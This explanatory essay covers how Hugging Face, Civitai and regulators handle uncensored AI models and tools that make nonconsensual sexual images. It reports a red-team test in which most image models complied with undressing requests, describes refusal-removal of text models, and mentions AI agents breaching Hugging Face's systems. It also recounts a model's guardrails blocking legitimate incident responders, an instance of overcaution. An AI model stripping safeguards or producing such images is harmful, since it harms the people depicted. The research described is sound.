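Hugging Face's content policy prohibits sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without consent, and publishing other people's private information, according to *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* by ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms of service. The policy also prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Hugging Face reserves the right to moderate other material if advances in AI create new risks, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related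 Content Moderation*.

Hugging Face can remove a file, block access to it, or suspend or close the uploader's account. An uploader who disagrees can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute settlement body, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face introduced an earlier version of the policy in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), which called consent a core value and said the company would help users and uploaders settle conflicts, "intervening only when necessary".

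Hugging Face changed its terms under pressure from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, which had warned the company that Australians were using models from the hub to make child sexual exploitation material. Under the new terms, which eSafety announced in November 2025, account holders must take steps before uploading a model to minimise the risk that people will use it to generate such material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face has to enforce this rule when it learns of a breach, and eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if the company doesn't.

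### Labels, access gates and file scans

An uploader can add a "Not For All Audiences" tag to a model card, which makes visitors click through a warning about sensitive content before they can view the page. Hugging Face created the tag to spare people violent and sexual content they hadn't asked for, according to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*. Staff sometimes step in when the tag is missing. In *Add not-for-all-audiences tag* (2024), staff member davanstrien publicly asked an owner to add it.

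Lin and colleagues found the tag on only 16.52% of the uncensored models they identified. This suggests that the tag is a poor way to find uncensored models, but it is weaker evidence that five in six uploaders broke a rule. An uncensored coding model may have nothing violent or sexual on its page, so its uploader could reasonably leave the tag off. The count also includes official releases that never had safeguards.

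Uploaders can also put their files behind an access gate, which requires visitors to accept conditions before downloading. At least one uncensored model on the hub has one. The gate may deter casual visitors, but the uploader can't control what people do after they accept, and anyone who posts a copy under another account can omit the gate.

Some model files can run hidden code on a user's computer when loaded. According to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, the security company Protect AI scans models on the hub for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading a model. A clean scan doesn't show how the model will answer a harmful request.

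### How reports work

To report a model, a user clicks a menu on its page, picks a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, a broken model or something else) and writes a description. The report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. Reports about comments go to the company's moderators instead.

A public report can warn other users and gives the uploader a chance to reply. It works badly for a woman who has found an adapter that makes sexual images of her, because her complaint would draw attention to the file. Hugging Face also acts on private reports. In *Illegal or restricted content*, the staff member no-mad flagged a page after a private report had led the company to prohibited images in the page's gallery. The owner could still edit the page, and no-mad offered to reinstate it once the owner had removed the images or added safeguards. This is a sensible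 response to a careless owner, but it would do little to stop someone who had built the page for abuse.

Lin and colleagues write that Hugging Face intervenes against uncensored models only after users report them. Much of the enforcement therefore depends on volunteers who come across bad uploads and report them.

### The AI Forensics test of image tools

Besides models, Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million Spaces, demos that anyone can run in a web browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined whether people could use these Spaces to make sexual images of others without their consent.

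The researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task, up to 100 for each, and used a language model to analyze the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked their output for explicit content, and none checked the user's prompt or picture. The share with safeguards could be somewhat higher, since some Spaces may pass requests to an outside service with its own filters.

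They then tested nine models behind the image-editing Spaces at the top of Hugging Face's default ranking. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one plainly worded request to undress that person. Seven complied. The sample is small, but these models were among the easiest for a visitor to find.

To find out what people actually ask for, the researchers published image-editing Spaces of their own, which recorded every request and returned an error instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests:

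| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or otherwise sexualising the person pictured | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Of the people whom users wanted to undress or sexualise, 95% were women. Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because they hadn't advertised their Spaces as sexual. It could also be too high, because someone who got an error may have reworded the request and been counted twice. ChatGPT and Gemini also refuse such requests, so the people who make them probably go to tools that might accept them. The figure applies to a few image-editing Spaces, not to Hugging Face's users in general, but even a much lower one would mean these tools attract a lot of abuse.

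Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image tools had adopted, and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform wasn't technically possible. In a letter to the company, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), US Senator Margaret Hassan refers to both statements and asks what Hugging Face had tried and how victims can report a tool. In France, the High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, a police reporting service and the media regulator, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

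A week after the report, the researchers announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. They ran it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could (AI Forensics, *Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). This suggests that Hugging Face could do much more than wait for reports, though it doesn't directly contradict the company, because testing a Space once takes far less work than checking every picture it produces. Before using such a test to block Spaces automatically, the company would need to know how often the test flags Spaces that can't produce these images.

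### Uncensored text models

Hugging Face's rules are much less clear about text models. Lin and colleagues treat uploading an uncensored model as a breach of the content policy. But the clause on hacking concerns models designed for that purpose, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, points out that a model with its safeguards removed wasn't necessarily designed for attacks. In July 2026, the hub had more than 6,500 models whose tags suggest missing safeguards.

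In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a model whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. A month later, the same account still offered other models it described as unrestricted, and other accounts still offered models they openly promoted for attacks. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only that model.

Gorwa and Veale (2023), in an early study of hubs, considered the moderation of models a difficult policy problem. Part of the difficulty is that a moderator can judge a photograph by looking at it, but has to run a model to find out what it does. Moderators with little time are likely to rely on the model's name and description instead. GitHub does this openly for some kinds of content. Its *Synthetic media and AI tools* says that GitHub bans projects that encourage or suggest using AI to make sexual images of people without their consent,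 and that it considers how a project is configured and marketed.

Judging a project by its marketing works well against people who advertise abuse, but an uploader can avoid the rule by giving the same file a blander name. The removed model might have stayed up if its maker had left "offensive" out of the title.

### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai is a hub used mainly for image models and adapters. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants made to imitate real people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's summary of the study, also titled *Deepfakes on Demand*, 96% of the variants targeted women, and many showed signs that their makers intended them for sexual images, which the hubs' terms prohibited.

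In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned content depicting real people. It then deleted at least 50,000 models, according to research by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. The payment companies had evidently achieved what Civitai's earlier terms had not. A hub that sells anything needs to take card payments, so it can't easily ignore a threat to withdraw that service. But payment companies could use the same threat against lawful material, and the hub's users have no say in their decisions.

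Many of the deleted models soon turned up elsewhere. Reporters used a list from Wagner and Cetinic to find more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face (404 Media, *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). Other reporters found deepfake models there (Transformer, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*). Most of these seemed to come from an effort to archive Civitai, and many were LoRA adapters made for pornographic image generators. Hugging Face removed some of the models these reporters reported, but not all.

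If both numbers are right, about a tenth of the deleted models reappeared on the largest hub. Others may survive on smaller sites and private disks, as happens with copies of uncensored text models. The ban still seems to have made most of these adapters harder to find, which matters when many of the people who misuse them have little technical skill. It would have done more if Hugging Face had also blocked re-uploads of the same files, which for exact copies would only require comparing file hashes.

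### What licences require

Developers can also set conditions for people who modify their models. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 lets people change and share the model if they pass on the licence, display the words "Built with Llama" and put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. They must also follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which bans, among other things, creating malware and intentionally removing safety measures.

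Google's terms for Gemma 3 require anyone who shares a modified version to state that they changed the files and to bind recipients to Google's list of prohibited uses. That list includes attempts to get around safety filters. An uncensored version of Gemma 3 would therefore appear to breach these terms.

Most of Alibaba's Qwen models have the much simpler Apache 2.0 licence. People who share a modified version have to include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed, but the licence doesn't restrict what they train the model to do. By 10a Labs' figures, roughly 30% of uncensored repositories derive from Qwen, 30% from Llama and 10% from Gemma, so even if Meta and Google enforced their licences perfectly, they would reach only about two fifths of these repositories.

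Enforcement is far from perfect. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, which they traced to 98 open-source models. At least 25.5% of those models, or about 25, were used in ways that broke their licences. The study that traced IBM's Granite derivatives also found that uploaders often list a less restrictive licence than the parent model's. A user who follows the licence on a model card may therefore unknowingly break the developer's terms.

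Public examples of anyone enforcing a licence against a modified model are hard to find. In one case, a Hugging Face co-founder removed a model that imitated the singing voice of Xi Jinping, China's president. The co-founder cited the terms of separate software behind the model, which prohibited political uses, and Hugging Face's own rule against impersonation without consent. But the hub still had similar models of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*.

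A developer has little to gain from enforcing a licence against a hobbyist. It would have to identify the person behind a pseudonym and prove where the weights came from, and it would probably recover no money. A licence has more force against an identifiable company with customers, and that company's lawyers will read the terms before it ships a product.

### When EU law treats a modifier as a provider

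The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original. For language models, a common estimate of training compute is:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and C is the number of arithmetic operations. Suppose a clinic trains an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 medical question-and-answer pairs of 500 tokens each, and goes through the data three times. The clinic trains on 75 million tokens in total, while Meta trained the original model on about 15 trillion.

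| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Threshold (one third) | 7.2 × 10²³ ÷ 3 | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Clinic's adapter | 6 × 8 billion × 75 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The threshold is about 67,000 times the adapter's compute. The formula also overstates the adapter's share, because LoRA training skips some of the calculations that full training needs. To become a provider, the clinic would have to train the model on about 5 trillion tokens, far more than a hobbyist or a university group could afford.

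If a modifier does not know how much compute the original developer used, the guidelines use a threshold of one third of 10²³ operations for most models. The compute used for the clinic's adapter would still be about 9,000 times too small to meet it.

The rule measures how much training someone did, not how much they changed the model's behaviour. Merging two models requires no further training, and people can remove a model's refusals with very little computing power. The makers of uncensored models and safety patches will therefore almost never count as providers.

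This gap is smaller than it seems, because a provider's ordinary duties are mostly paperwork, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. For someone who modifies a model, these duties cover only the modification. Only providers of the most powerful models, which the law classes as posing systemic risk, have to evaluate them for serious dangers. Lowering the threshold would give hobbyists more paperwork but add hardly any safety tests. The clinic could have separate duties under the AI Act if it built its model into a medical product, however little compute it had used.

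In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, or that lack reasonable safeguards against making such images. The ban was due to take effect on 2 December 2026, once the Council of the EU had formally adopted it.

Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports the argument that the ban won't address the problem because the tools are on Hugging Face and don't need to be apps. This may be too pessimistic about Spaces, since a web page that undresses people on request works much like an app. It is harder to know who would be responsible for a Space, because its creator may be a hobbyist who connected someone else's model to a web page, while Hugging Face often supplies the computers that run it. The argument is stronger for a downloadable adapter, which does nothing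 until someone loads it into another program.

### How strict should hubs be?

The best argument for stricter hosting rules is that there are few enough hubs for a regulator to talk to each one, which would be impossible with uploaders. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes a supply chain in which tens of developers and tens of distribution platforms serve thousands of people who modify models and millions who use them. The same study found that sexual AI videos online come disproportionately from a small number of models, and that a few platforms distribute most of the variants. For similar reasons, eSafety compares hubs to app stores and calls them gatekeepers.

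Critics of strict rules say that determined people can remove safeguards themselves. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts this but told Stokel-Walker that offering models without safeguards on a mass scale is a different matter. The evidence on image tools supports him, because people who want a fake nude picture but can't train a model depend on someone else to host one.

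Hugging Face's *Policy docs* describe the company's position as "responsible openness". After AI agents broke into its systems in 2026, its security team tried to use a leading American model for the defence, but the model's guardrails stopped them. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the team switched to the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2. Hugging Face complained that such guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The incident is a good argument for having models that no single company controls, but a weaker one for hosting uncensored models, because the team used a model that its developer had released to everyone.

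The developer of a tool that removes refusals told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, said he felt torn about whether hubs should host the resulting models.

Open modification also has uses other than removing safeguards, such as HiveTraceLab's Russian guard and the academic repairs of DeepSeek's models. Their makers didn't need the original developer's permission. Requiring hubs to approve every modified model before publication would probably hurt projects like these more than it would hurt makers of uncensored models, who could move to a site with looser checks.

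The two sides are often talking about different files. An adapter that makes sexual images of a particular woman without her consent has no legitimate use, and a moderator can usually recognise it from its name and sample pictures. Hubs could block such adapters before publication with little effect on research. An uncensored text model might help a security team or a criminal, and a moderator can't tell which from the file. Banning all such models would hinder legitimate users, and so far there is little evidence of how much harm it would prevent.
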